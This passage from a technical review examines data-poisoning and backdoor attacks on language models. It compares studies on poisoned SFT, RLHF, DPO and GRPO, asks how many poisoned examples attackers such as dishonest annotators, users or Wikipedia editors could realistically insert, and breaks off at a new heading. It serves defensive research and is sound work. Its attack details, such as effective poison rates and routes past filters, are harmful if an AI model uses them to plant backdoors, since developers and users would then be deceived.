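Unlike Zhan and colleagues' RL stage, this one greatly improved the agents' accuracy, and the poisoned models remained about as capable as a clean one. After GRPO, the poisoned 4B agents started their command correctly on 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Both were still limited agents, since only about 12% of their commands exactly matched the reference answer. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, which rules out ordinary training as the cause.

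The results also depend on how the attacker wrote the poison. The figures in the table come from the more effective of two designs. With the other design, even the ordinary trigger had a success rate of only 3.2% over 32 attempts after GRPO.

### What counting 32 attempts does

If an attack has a probability p of working on each attempt at a prompt, the probability that it works at least once in 32 is

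1 − (1 − p)³²

The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a reasonable way to estimate danger, but it gives much higher numbers than experiments with one attempt per prompt, such as Zhan and colleagues'. The single-attempt figures, about 51% for the ordinary trigger and 2% for the rare one, are the right ones to compare with those experiments.

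Counting a success in any of 32 attempts can also hide a weakened backdoor. If the chance of success on a single attempt fell from 50% to 25% on every prompt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would stay above 99.9%. The stable 32-attempt rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% are therefore weak evidence on their own that the backdoor survived intact, but the single-attempt rates were stable too.

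Some prompts were also much more vulnerable than others. In one of the runs with the rare trigger, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded after GRPO. If every prompt had had the same 4.0% chance, 73% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. A small test set could easily miss such a backdoor or overstate its success rate.

### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

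Before SFT, the ordinary trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% over 32 attempts on the 4B models, while the rare trigger averaged 0.4%. The researchers' explanation is that these models had not yet learned the chat format, so they could have learned to associate the trigger with the command without being able to act on it in the test.

The runs behind these averages differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, one of the three 4B models had a success rate of 85.0% over 32 attempts before SFT, while another had 1.3%. The format explanation probably accounts for the general pattern, but not for why one model could act on the trigger so much earlier. A developer who tests only the base model and finds no backdoor can't conclude that the finished agent won't have one.

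SFT can thus make a backdoor visible as well as weaken it. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with examples already formatted as agent conversations, so the clean SFT stage did not need to teach the format and could only preserve or overwrite the behaviour. Clean post-training may therefore have opposite effects on poison from pretraining and poison from an earlier fine-tuning stage.

The pretraining experiment also used a large amount of poison. The main runs used 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts after GRPO was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attribute the higher rate with less poison to noise. With 250 documents, which were enough to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the success rate was zero in every run. Teaching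 a model to run a specific command may take more poison than teaching it to write gibberish, although the two studies also measured success at different stages.

### Is SFT really harder on backdoors than RL?

Differences in the number of updates and the learning rate could explain much of why SFT seemed to erode the backdoor in the coding experiment while RL seemed to preserve it. SFT had 20 times as many updates as RL and a learning rate 100 times as high (5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷). Adam-type optimisers make the size of each update roughly proportional to the learning rate, so by this crude measure SFT could have moved the weights about 2,000 times as far. The real ratio may be smaller, since one GRPO step can include several optimiser updates, but the gap is still large.

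Boisvert and colleagues' results with clean SFT support this explanation. They took models with a 50% poison rate and trained them on up to 5,000 clean examples for two epochs (about 310 updates) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The ASR on τ-Bench stayed above 90%. By the same measure, this clean stage was about 500 times weaker than Zhan and colleagues'. The higher poison rate probably also helped the backdoor survive, but the result shows that not every SFT setup erodes backdoors.

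RL can also weaken a backdoor a little. In the pretraining experiment, across three model sizes and two triggers, the single-attempt success rate fell during GRPO in five of the six cases and rose only for the 4B model with the ordinary trigger. The falls were small, and the runs varied widely. The clearest drop, from 5.2% to 2.2%, came in a separate single run of the 1.7B model with the rare trigger. The weakening looks like a side effect of training on clean tasks, since nothing in them corrected the behaviour directly.

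The evidence doesn't support a general rule that SFT removes backdoors and RL keeps them. A fair test would train copies of the same backdoored model with clean SFT and clean RL, using the same tasks and settings that change the weights by similar amounts. The two methods would probably still differ in how much of the backdoor they remove, because SFT makes each entire clean answer more likely, whereas GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the model's own attempts. Nobody has measured how large the difference between the methods is.

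### How short these RL runs were

OLMo 3's RL stage has about 520 times as many prompts as the shop-assistant and command-line experiments, which used 200 tasks, and about 65 times as many as the coding experiment, which used 1,600. The GRPO stage for the command-line agents took eight or nine hours on four GPUs. Commercial developers rarely publish the length of their RL runs, but Cursor's "large-scale" RL stage was presumably much longer.

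A longer run would produce more side effects, so the short tests probably overstate how much of a weak backdoor survives production RL. Zhan and colleagues' extra SFT runs suggest that additional clean training can weaken a backdoor substantially. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's ASR from 20% to 17%. When they continued with 4,871 new records, it fell to 2% after a further 3,100 updates. The new records were failed attempts at bug fixes, and the comparison run on the old data was shorter, so the new data may not explain the drop. Still, production recipes contain far more varied data than these tests.

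However, more RL steps would not directly train away a backdoor whose trigger never appears. A strong backdoor like the shop assistant's might last through a long run, but the short tests can't show whether it would. More varied tasks would make an ordinary trigger, such as a file path, more likely to appear during training. The agent might then run the attacker's command in the developer's training environment, where monitoring could catch it even if the reward didn't penalize it. A rare string would almost never appear by accident, so longer training on more varied tasks would do little to help the developer find a backdoor that uses one as its trigger.

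## Do small RLHF and DPO experiments resemble real preference training?

Task-reward RL mostly takes its rewards from programs, which an outsider can't easily tamper with. Preference tuning depends on judgements of which of two answers is better, often made by contractors the developer hires. A dishonest contractor could add a trigger to some prompts and mark the worse answer as better. Researchers have tried this attack on DPO and on PPO with a reward model, which most of them call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their experiments mostly use a fixed public dataset and one round of training.

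### How a flipped pair acts on the model

For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training a reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the same function as in the earlier DPO formula. The loss is small when the better answer already scores much higher.

If a reward model scores a refusal two points above a harmful answer, a correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.13 and a flipped pair has a loss of 2.13. The flipped pair's gradient on the two scores is about seven times as large. If every flipped pair contains the trigger, the reward model can fit all the data by reversing its ranking only when the trigger is present.

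This doesn't yet change the language model. PPO does that in a separate stage, by maximising

E(r(x, y)) − β × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_SFT(·|x))

Here π is the model in training, and E is the average over the prompts and the answers y that π writes to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those answers have drifted from the SFT model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that drift. The attacker's pairs aren't in the formula, so they matter only through r, and only if π writes the answers that r wrongly rewards.

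In a simplified case, the model complies with a triggered request with probability p and otherwise refuses, and the misled reward model scores compliance Δ points higher. The reward then pushes the log-odds of compliance by

p × (1 − p) × Δ

If the model complies half the time, the push is 0.25Δ. If it complies once in a thousand times, the push is about 0.001Δ, or 250 times weaker, and the penalty counteracts any resulting change.

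DPO needs neither a reward model nor the model's own answers. For each pair, it minimises the loss given earlier,

−log σ(βm)

where m is how much more the log-probability of y⁺ has risen than that of y⁻ since the stage began. When the attacker has flipped the pair, y⁺ is the harmful answer, and a training step on it directly raises that answer's probability relative to the refusal's.

DPO only compares the two answers in each pair. If a poisoned pair ranks a harmful answer above a refusal, the model can reduce the loss by making the refusal less likely without making the harmful answer likely enough to appear. A test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests that this difference between preferring an answer and writing it matters. The researchers trained two models with one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF and poisoned 10% of the pairs to make the models criticise AI whenever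 a prompt concerned it. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers, but that preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a mathematical analysis of flipped labels in DPO, notes that flipping a preference has a less predictable effect on a model than changing a numerical reward.

### Misleading a reward model and carrying the backdoor through PPO

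Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the full RLHF pipeline on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this attacker by adding the trigger to random prompts among the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

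The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer answer higher when the test prompt contained the trigger.

| Pairs flipped | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% at every rate, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. A 7B model that exactly reversed its clean ranking would score about 27%, so poisoning 5% of the pairs was enough to reverse the ranking almost completely.

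Rando and Tramèr then trained the language models for one epoch of PPO with the poisoned 7B reward models. They used a clean reward model to score the answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when they flipped at least 5% of the pairs, about ten times the share needed to mislead the reward model. The two sizes of language model became vulnerable at about the same rate.

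The second step is harder, probably because PPO can only reward compliant answers that the model samples. At a rate of 5%, one pass through the prompts gives the model about 2,130 chances to answer a triggered request. If it complied once in a thousand times, PPO would have about two compliant answers to reward.

A second PPO epoch made the attack work at a 3% poison rate, though less well than one epoch at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, because the dataset size never changed and the poison also reversed the reward model less thoroughly at 3%. Poisoning only prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but the backdoor then generalised poorly to other kinds of harm.

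They report that poisoned SFT alone did not create a backdoor that worked on new prompts, and they credit RLHF with spreading it. But SFT alone can be enough. Sanderson and colleagues later used SFT with 90 poisoned refusals and got an attack success rate above 90% on new prompts.

The 5% threshold for PPO is also uncertain. Rando and Tramèr put poisoned conversations into the SFT data too, for simplicity, and say the attack also works without them. Sanderson and colleagues flipped 5% of the preference pairs after SFT on clean data and found almost no effect. Their SFT data included 4,500 refusal examples, whereas Rando and Tramèr used the preferred answers from HH-RLHF. A model trained on many explicit refusals probably complies less often before PPO, which would leave PPO with fewer harmful answers to reward. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the studies also used different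 models and measures of success.

The trained models fell short of a modern assistant. When asked whether to run over someone blocking a car, the clean 7B model replied "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr warn that their pipeline was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

### Rewarding longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an annotator who can rank answers but not edit prompts. The annotator's aim was to make the model write longer answers, which take more compute to produce. They trained LLaMA 7B on clean Alpaca data, then trained a reward model for two epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of 330,000 safety preferences, and ran one epoch of PPO.

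The average answer had 63 tokens after clean training. Flipping 5% of the pairs, chosen at random from those in which annotators had rejected the longer answer, raised the average to 74. Searching the whole dataset for the most useful pairs to flip raised it to 86. The model trained on these selected pairs wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for random flips. Even with this selection, the attack failed when 1% of the pairs were flipped and needed at least 3%.

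They also tried to limit the effect to questions beginning with "How". The model wrote longer answers to 70% of those questions but also to 54% of the others, so the attacker had only limited control over which questions were affected.

These results show that poisoning a reward model can work after clean SFT, which seems to conflict with what Sanderson and colleagues found for harmful requests. The target behaviour may explain the difference. Any model sometimes writes a longer answer than usual, so PPO can reward longer answers from the first step, whereas a model that has learned to refuse rarely produces a harmful answer to reward. In another run, Wang and colleagues rewarded exclamation marks, and their frequency rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Nobody seems to have compared a common and a rare behaviour in the same pipeline.

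Testing the reward model alone can also mislead. Among reward models trained for one, two or three epochs, the one-epoch model favored long answers most strongly, but the language model trained against it with PPO gave the shortest answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a successful attack on the reward model doesn't guarantee a successful attack on the language model.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

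Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that flipping 0.5% of preference pairs can backdoor a model trained with DPO, while PPO needs at least 4%. They used the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with LoRA for two to five epochs.

The 0.5% figure applies only to an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip after training a copy of the model on the clean dataset. An ordinary annotator couldn't do this. The table compares this selection with random flips for Llama 2, using GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5.

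| Pairs flipped | Random, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

On Llama 2, poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs by selection had the same effect after five epochs as poisoning 4% at random. After two epochs, poisoning 0.5% had almost no effect, regardless of how the pairs were chosen. On Mistral and Gemma, poisoning 0.5% by selection had less effect than poisoning 4% at random, even after five epochs. The pairs selected for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those selected for the other two models, so an attacker who used the wrong model to select pairs might gain little.

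When preference labels were flipped at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO no more vulnerable than PPO and put the threshold for both at 4% to 5%. However, their side-by-side comparison used a rate of 10%, at which both methods may already be thoroughly poisoned, so it could easily have missed a difference at lower rates.

Sanderson and colleagues did find a difference between poisoning DPO pairs and poisoning only the reward model, using random flips and a single epoch. On Qwen3 1.7B, flipping 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave the 92.8% success rate already described, and flipping 2% gave 100%, whereas poisoning only the reward model had almost no effect.

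Other differences between those runs could have contributed. Sanderson and colleagues used full fine-tuning and a penalty strength of 0.1 for DPO, but LoRA and a penalty strength of 0.3 for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a weaker penalty made DPO easier to poison, so the stronger one may have protected the PPO models. Sanderson and colleagues label their PPO grid as Qwen3 1.7B, but elsewhere they describe that model as entirely resistant to the combined attack that succeeds in the grid, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same model. The PPO reward scores for Llama 3 8B show the same pattern, with no effect from a poisoned reward model alone.

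### Twenty-two models at the same poison rate

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion weights, all trained with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The paper measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data.

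Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi 1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen 1.5 14B. It could also vary widely between targets for the same model. Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. The choice of trigger mattered as much. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers at the same poison rate.

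Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion weights to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi 1.5 family, the larger of the two models was more resistant.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation to the results. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, it was

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

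where f is the frequency of the target with the trigger and r is the poison rate. They take this as evidence that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically. The equation suggests the opposite for very low rates. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the equation gives 4.5% at a rate of 3% but only 0.25% at 1%, and barely more than a clean model at 0.1%. The fit is rough for some models. For Qwen 1.5 14B it gives about 6% at a rate of 3%, where the measured increase was 65 points.

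A second attack used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, a trigger lowered every model's helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points but its honesty score by at most 12. A backdoor's strength therefore depends on which quality the attacker targets, even within one dataset.

Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods on Llama 2 7B, using HH-RLHF. The targeted quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO, between 28 and 29 with three of the other methods, and 23 with IPO, but the IPO models also changed more on prompts without the trigger. rDPO, which is meant to cope with noisy labels, gave almost no protection. The results of DPO tests probably hold for closely related methods.

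### What production preference training adds

In these experiments, the answers in the preference data came from older models, and nobody collected more after training began. A developer may instead collect data in several rounds, with its latest model writing new answers for annotators to compare. This should help an attacker who takes part in every round, because once the model sometimes complies with triggered requests, the next round will contain more harmful answers to mark as better, and PPO will have more of them to reward. If the attacker takes part in only one round, later clean rounds should work against the backdoor. None of these studies tested either case. In the closest experiment, by Sanderson and colleagues, a backdoor from poisoned DPO data lasted through PPO, but the reward model used for PPO was also poisoned.

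The largest reward model Rando and Tramèr tested, with 13 billion weights, was about as easy to poison as the one with 7 billion. A much larger one might learn to link the trigger to the reversed ranking from fewer pairs, since larger models often learn more from each example. That would raise attack success slightly, but it wouldn't help PPO find answers the language model never writes. No reward model in these experiments was large enough to test this.

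Feedback from models or rules should make a contractor's attack much harder. In OLMo 3's DPO data, the preferred answer always comes from the stronger of two models, so a contractor has no individual judgement to flip. A contractor could still supply triggered prompts, but the stronger model would probably refuse the harmful ones, as with rewritten answers in SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO with rule-based rewards also removes this opportunity for attack, but they didn't test it. They note that other researchers have poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generate the answers. If a model judges the answers, a bias or backdoor in it could affect every label it writes.

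Longer PPO runs should raise attack success if the training prompts still include the trigger. A second PPO epoch raised it in Rando and Tramèr's test, and Wang and colleagues also got stronger attacks with up to three epochs. Both groups reused the poisoned prompts from the reward model's training data. If a developer ran PPO on prompts from another source, the trigger might never appear, and a reward model trained on reversed rankings would then have no triggered answers to reward, however long the training ran.

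The effect of using different preference data is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues ran their attack on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF at a 5% poisoning rate. Random flips made answers longer than the clean model's on 57% of prompts with the first dataset but only 43% with the second. Flipping selected pairs instead raised these figures to 73% and 69%. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning partly because it already has to cope with disagreement among annotators. Cleaner data might therefore make a model more sensitive to flipped pairs, but it would also make those pairs easier to spot.

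The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF is also much narrower than a production mixture. The roughly 2,130 pairs that Rando and Tramèr needed would be about 1% of OLMo 3's full mix of 200,000 pairs, but 18% of its 11,881 safety pairs. It is unknown which percentage is the better guide.

### Which findings should carry over

The easier step in Rando and Tramèr's attack, reversing a reward model with a few hundred poisoned pairs, will probably also work against developers who train reward models on human labels. It worked at both model sizes, did not require choosing particular pairs, and did not reduce the reward model's ordinary accuracy.

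The ordering of DPO and PPO by vulnerability is likely to hold when the attacker wants something the SFT model almost never does. Both the formulas and the results of Sanderson and colleagues support this. The ordering is less likely to hold for behaviours the model already shows occasionally, such as long answers, because PPO can then find and reward them. The evidence from Pathmanathan and colleagues for a general ordering is weaker than their headline figures suggest, since the two methods were equally vulnerable to random flips.

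A developer's settings could also reverse the order, because a model might learn less of the poisoned behavior from a brief DPO stage at a very low learning rate than from a long PPO run that repeatedly shows it the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a DPO learning rate about 175 times OLMo 3's, and Sanderson and colleagues also used one much higher than OLMo 3's.

The exact poison rates are unlikely to carry over to production. In *PoisonBench*, the effect of a 3% rate ranged from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the model, trigger and target. The thresholds also changed with the number of epochs, the dataset and the way the researchers chose pairs. Most of these studies kept the dataset the same size, so the number of flipped pairs and their share changed together. They don't show whether the roughly 640 flipped pairs behind Sanderson and colleagues' 92.8% result would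 work as well among 200,000 pairs as among 42,537.

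## Could a real attacker reach the poison rates used?

A poisoning experiment starts with the bad examples already in the training data. Rando and Tramèr's attack needed about 2,130 flipped preference pairs, and Sanderson and colleagues' SFT attack needed 90 poisoned refusals. A real attacker would first have to get that many examples past whoever assembles the data.

He et al. doubt that outsiders can often reach these rates. Developers treat data as a valuable resource and keep it away from ordinary users for legal and safety reasons. Even the web text in Llama's pretraining data goes through safety filters, text cleaning and quality filters. Post-training data is even harder to reach because it is "generated and annotated under the supervision of developers". He et al. tabulated the published attacks and found that most assume the attacker can add or change training examples, without properly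 justifying that assumption. They don't conclude that poisoning is harmless, and they want researchers to study attacks through real weak points such as web crawling.

Wan and colleagues had argued the opposite two years earlier, pointing out that popular models learn from data supplied by users, crowdworkers and the web. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that people typed into its online interface. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model, learned from more than a thousand public datasets. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of training tasks, was open to submissions from anyone. Wan and colleagues assumed that an attacker could place 50 to 500 examples in such data.

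The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a developer can supervise data that outsiders write. How much an outsider could do depends on whether they control the prompt, the answer or the judgement of which answer is better. It also depends on how many of their examples get through. If each submitted example has a probability p of reaching the training set, an attacker who needs k poisoned examples must submit about

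k / p

To place 50 examples, the attacker would need 100 submissions if half got through and 5,000 if one in a hundred did. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the fraction that gets through for web comments, but nobody seems to have measured it for any route into post-training data.

### Public datasets

Developers take much of their SFT data from public collections, whose maintainers decide what goes in. One contributor could plausibly supply a few hundred examples. That may be enough poison in total, but it would all be in one or two tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into two training tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. The attack was reliable only when they spread the same number of examples over dozens of tasks.

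An attacker who publishes a whole dataset could supply tens of thousands of examples, but would have to persuade a developer to use it, and large recipes use few sources (OLMo 3's SFT set has 16).

When a developer has a model write new answers to contributed prompts, the contributor controls only the prompts and cannot carry out an attack that depends on a harmful answer.

### Hired annotators

Annotators write example answers, compare pairs of answers, or do both. Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of infiltrating them is "less well studied" than the feasibility of poisoning the web. Zhang and colleagues doubt that attackers often have such access, but accept that it would allow a more potent attack.

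Suppose one dishonest annotator writes 40 answers or compares 240 pairs a day, and poisons one in ten to avoid notice. That gives about 80 poisoned answers or 500 flipped pairs in a month of 21 working days. At that rate, the annotator would need just over a month to write Sanderson and colleagues' 90 refusals and just over four months to flip Rando and Tramèr's 2,130 pairs. Real working speeds vary a lot, so only the order of magnitude matters.

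Checks would slow the annotator down. If three people judge each pair and the majority decides, a flipped label counts only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake. If honest annotators err with probability e, the share of flips that get through is

1 − (1 − e)²

If three people judge each pair and the majority wins, one attacker's flipped label gets through 36% of the time when honest annotators choose the worse answer a fifth of the time, and about 10% of the time when they do so one time in twenty. Honest annotators probably disagree less about an openly harmful answer than about which of two essays reads better. At 10%, one annotator would need more than a year to get through the 640 or so flipped pairs that backdoored a small model in Sanderson and colleagues' DPO runs. Most developers don't say how many people judge each pair.

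Rando and Tramèr call the poisoning rates their attack needed to survive PPO "likely impractical". If 100 annotators shared the work equally, 5% of the pairs would be the entire output of five of them. Attacks on DPO needed less poison, though, so their conclusion may not apply to all preference tuning.

### User conversations and ratings

Chatbot companies also train their models on answers that users rate up or down. A user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far that restriction protects the model.

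The researchers simulated an attacker who prompts the model so that it gives a false answer about half the time, and who upvotes the false answers. The false claim was that an invented animal exists. They mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr 7B on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. On two-option questions, the model chose the false option 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves, as most poisoning experiments do, the figure was 97%.

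The restriction mattered far more when the model had to answer in its own words. With examples written by the researchers, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of answers. With ratings alone, it kept giving its original answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, since 200 poisoned examples were enough to put a known security flaw in 60% of the model's programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. PPO seems to have a similar bias towards behaviour the model already shows.

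The number of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their share, as with SFT. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. There is little other evidence on this for preference tuning, and this result comes from multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free text.

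One person could easily submit 100 or 200 ratings. But the simulation assumes that all of them reach the training set, whereas a developer with millions of users may train on only a small sample. If the developer used one rating in a thousand, the attacker would need to submit 100,000 to get about 100 into the training set. Those ratings would probably have to come from many accounts, and the developer could look for such coordinated activity. Hillel and colleagues used open models and couldn't evaluate the safeguards of commercial ones.

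User feedback has already caused problems without an attacker. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, as a sign of the risks. That case involved a very large user base, so it is weak evidence of what one malicious person could achieve.

### Web text

Most of the evidence on feasibility concerns pretraining. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied two weaknesses, one of which is that some datasets are lists of web links. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users of the dataset download from that domain. An attacker could often control at least 0.01% of such a dataset for under $60 a year.

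The other weakness is in Wikipedia, whose snapshots are a common source of training data. Volunteers revert most vandalism, but an edit that is live when Wikipedia takes a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below this figure.

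Souly and colleagues restate the estimate as up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, the corpus used for the original OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues give the calculation, in which Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data:

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028

This is an approximation because Carlini and colleagues counted documents rather than tokens. It also depends heavily on the corpus. Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer version, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

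The number of articles is more worrying than the percentage. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% is about 400,000. An attacker who edited only a thousandth of those would still have 400 poisoned documents, more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

Comment sections are a second way into pretraining data. The HALFLIFE researchers scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comment systems on 3.4%. They then simulated adding poisoned comments to those pages. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived Dolma 3's filters, which gives

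p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and roughly 6,000 of those pages would have comments. The researchers treated every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, although some presumably require an account or have moderators. Their comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 comments might therefore not be enough.

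None of these figures, including the 0.27% of a web corpus that an attacker might alter, transfers to post-training. Developers don't train assistants on raw web pages at that stage, and an edited article or a comment is not a prompt paired with an answer, as an SFT example is. Post-training datasets also usually contain the text itself instead of links, so buying old domains wouldn't change them.

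Web text can still enter post-training when a developer has a model turn pages into questions and answers. In the closest test, the HALFLIFE researchers had text rewritten for pretraining. Rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish or repetition, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. An attacker might therefore get a biased claim through this route more easily than a hidden trigger.

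Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In one image dataset, the only match was a domain squatter serving advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in a sample of modified domains from another. They checked only for this method, using data from 2022 and earlier.

### Fine-tuning services

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the whole dataset, so they can use any poison rate in the literature. The provider's filters are the main obstacle, and they were erratic in Bowen and colleagues' tests. But the customer changes only their own copy of the model, which other users never see.

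Attackers have a harder time when a company adapts a model with data it believes to be clean. According to He and colleagues, such companies collect their own data, and small datasets are easier to check. At one minute per example, a person could read 1,000 examples in about 17 hours. This gives a careful company an advantage, but a careless one could be easy to poison, since Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o-mini needed only 100 examples.

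### Third-party models

An attacker who publishes a model's weights also chooses its training data, the number of epochs and the rest of the recipe, so they could use any poison rate in the experiments. A developer who builds on the model would probably notice an attack that damages its ordinary abilities, as the attack on Zhan and colleagues' largest model did, but could easily miss a more careful one.

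A third-party model can also influence post-training even if the developer doesn't use its weights. If a teacher model that writes SFT answers has a hidden bias, the bias could spread through a very large number of ordinary-looking examples, as it did on a small scale in *Phantom Transfer*. But the teacher's maker wouldn't control the prompts, and mixing answers from several teachers would dilute any one teacher's bias.

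### Experimental rates and attacker reach

The table applies the poison rates from several experiments to a production-size set, either OLMo 3's 2,268,468 SFT examples or 200,000 preference pairs. The annotator's times use the assumptions above and don't include any checks by other annotators. The table leaves out fine-tuning customers and model publishers, who could supply any of these amounts, and web text, for which there is no estimate at this stage.

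| Study and stage | Poison in its own dataset | Same share of a production-size set | Who could supply the study's count | Who could supply the larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SFT | 200 of 1,200 (17%) | 378,000 | Dataset contributor; annotator in under three months | Nobody |
| Wan and colleagues, SFT | 100 of about 5,000 (2%) | 45,000 | Dataset contributor; annotator in just over a month | Publisher of a whole dataset |
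| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT | 90 of 24,500 (0.37%) | 8,300 | Dataset contributor; annotator in just over a month | Publisher of a whole dataset |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answering in German | 50 to 90 of 100,000 (0.05% to 0.09%) | 1,100 to 2,000 | Dataset contributor; annotator in about a month | Publisher of a whole dataset; annotator in one to two years |
| Hillel and colleagues, user ratings | 100 of 10,100 (1%) | 2,000 | One user, if the developer keeps the ratings | One user with many accounts |
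| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 640 of 42,537 (1.5%) | 3,000 | Annotator in over a month | Annotator in six months |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model and PPO | 2,130 of 42,537 (5%) | 10,000 | Annotator in over four months | Several annotators |

For SFT backdoors with a trigger, the study's count is probably the better guide, because adding unrelated clean data barely weakened the backdoors. One patient annotator or dataset contributor could therefore carry out those attacks, even though the percentages look impossible to match at production scale. For preference tuning, it is less clear which count applies, but one annotator might manage either count in the DPO row.

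By contrast, the poison in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* would make up a tenth of OLMo 3's SFT set, so the replication's results are more relevant to a malicious model publisher than to a malicious contractor.

For annotators and dataset contributors, p is still the largest unknown. A developer could measure it by having trusted people submit harmless marked examples through the usual contractors and counting how many reach the training set.

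## Can a cheap experiment predict an expensive one?

A developer could answer many questions about poisoning by planting a harmless backdoor in a full production run, but such a run costs too much to repeat for every attack, dataset and trigger. Researchers instead rely on small tests, which predict some things better than others.

### What a prediction could mean

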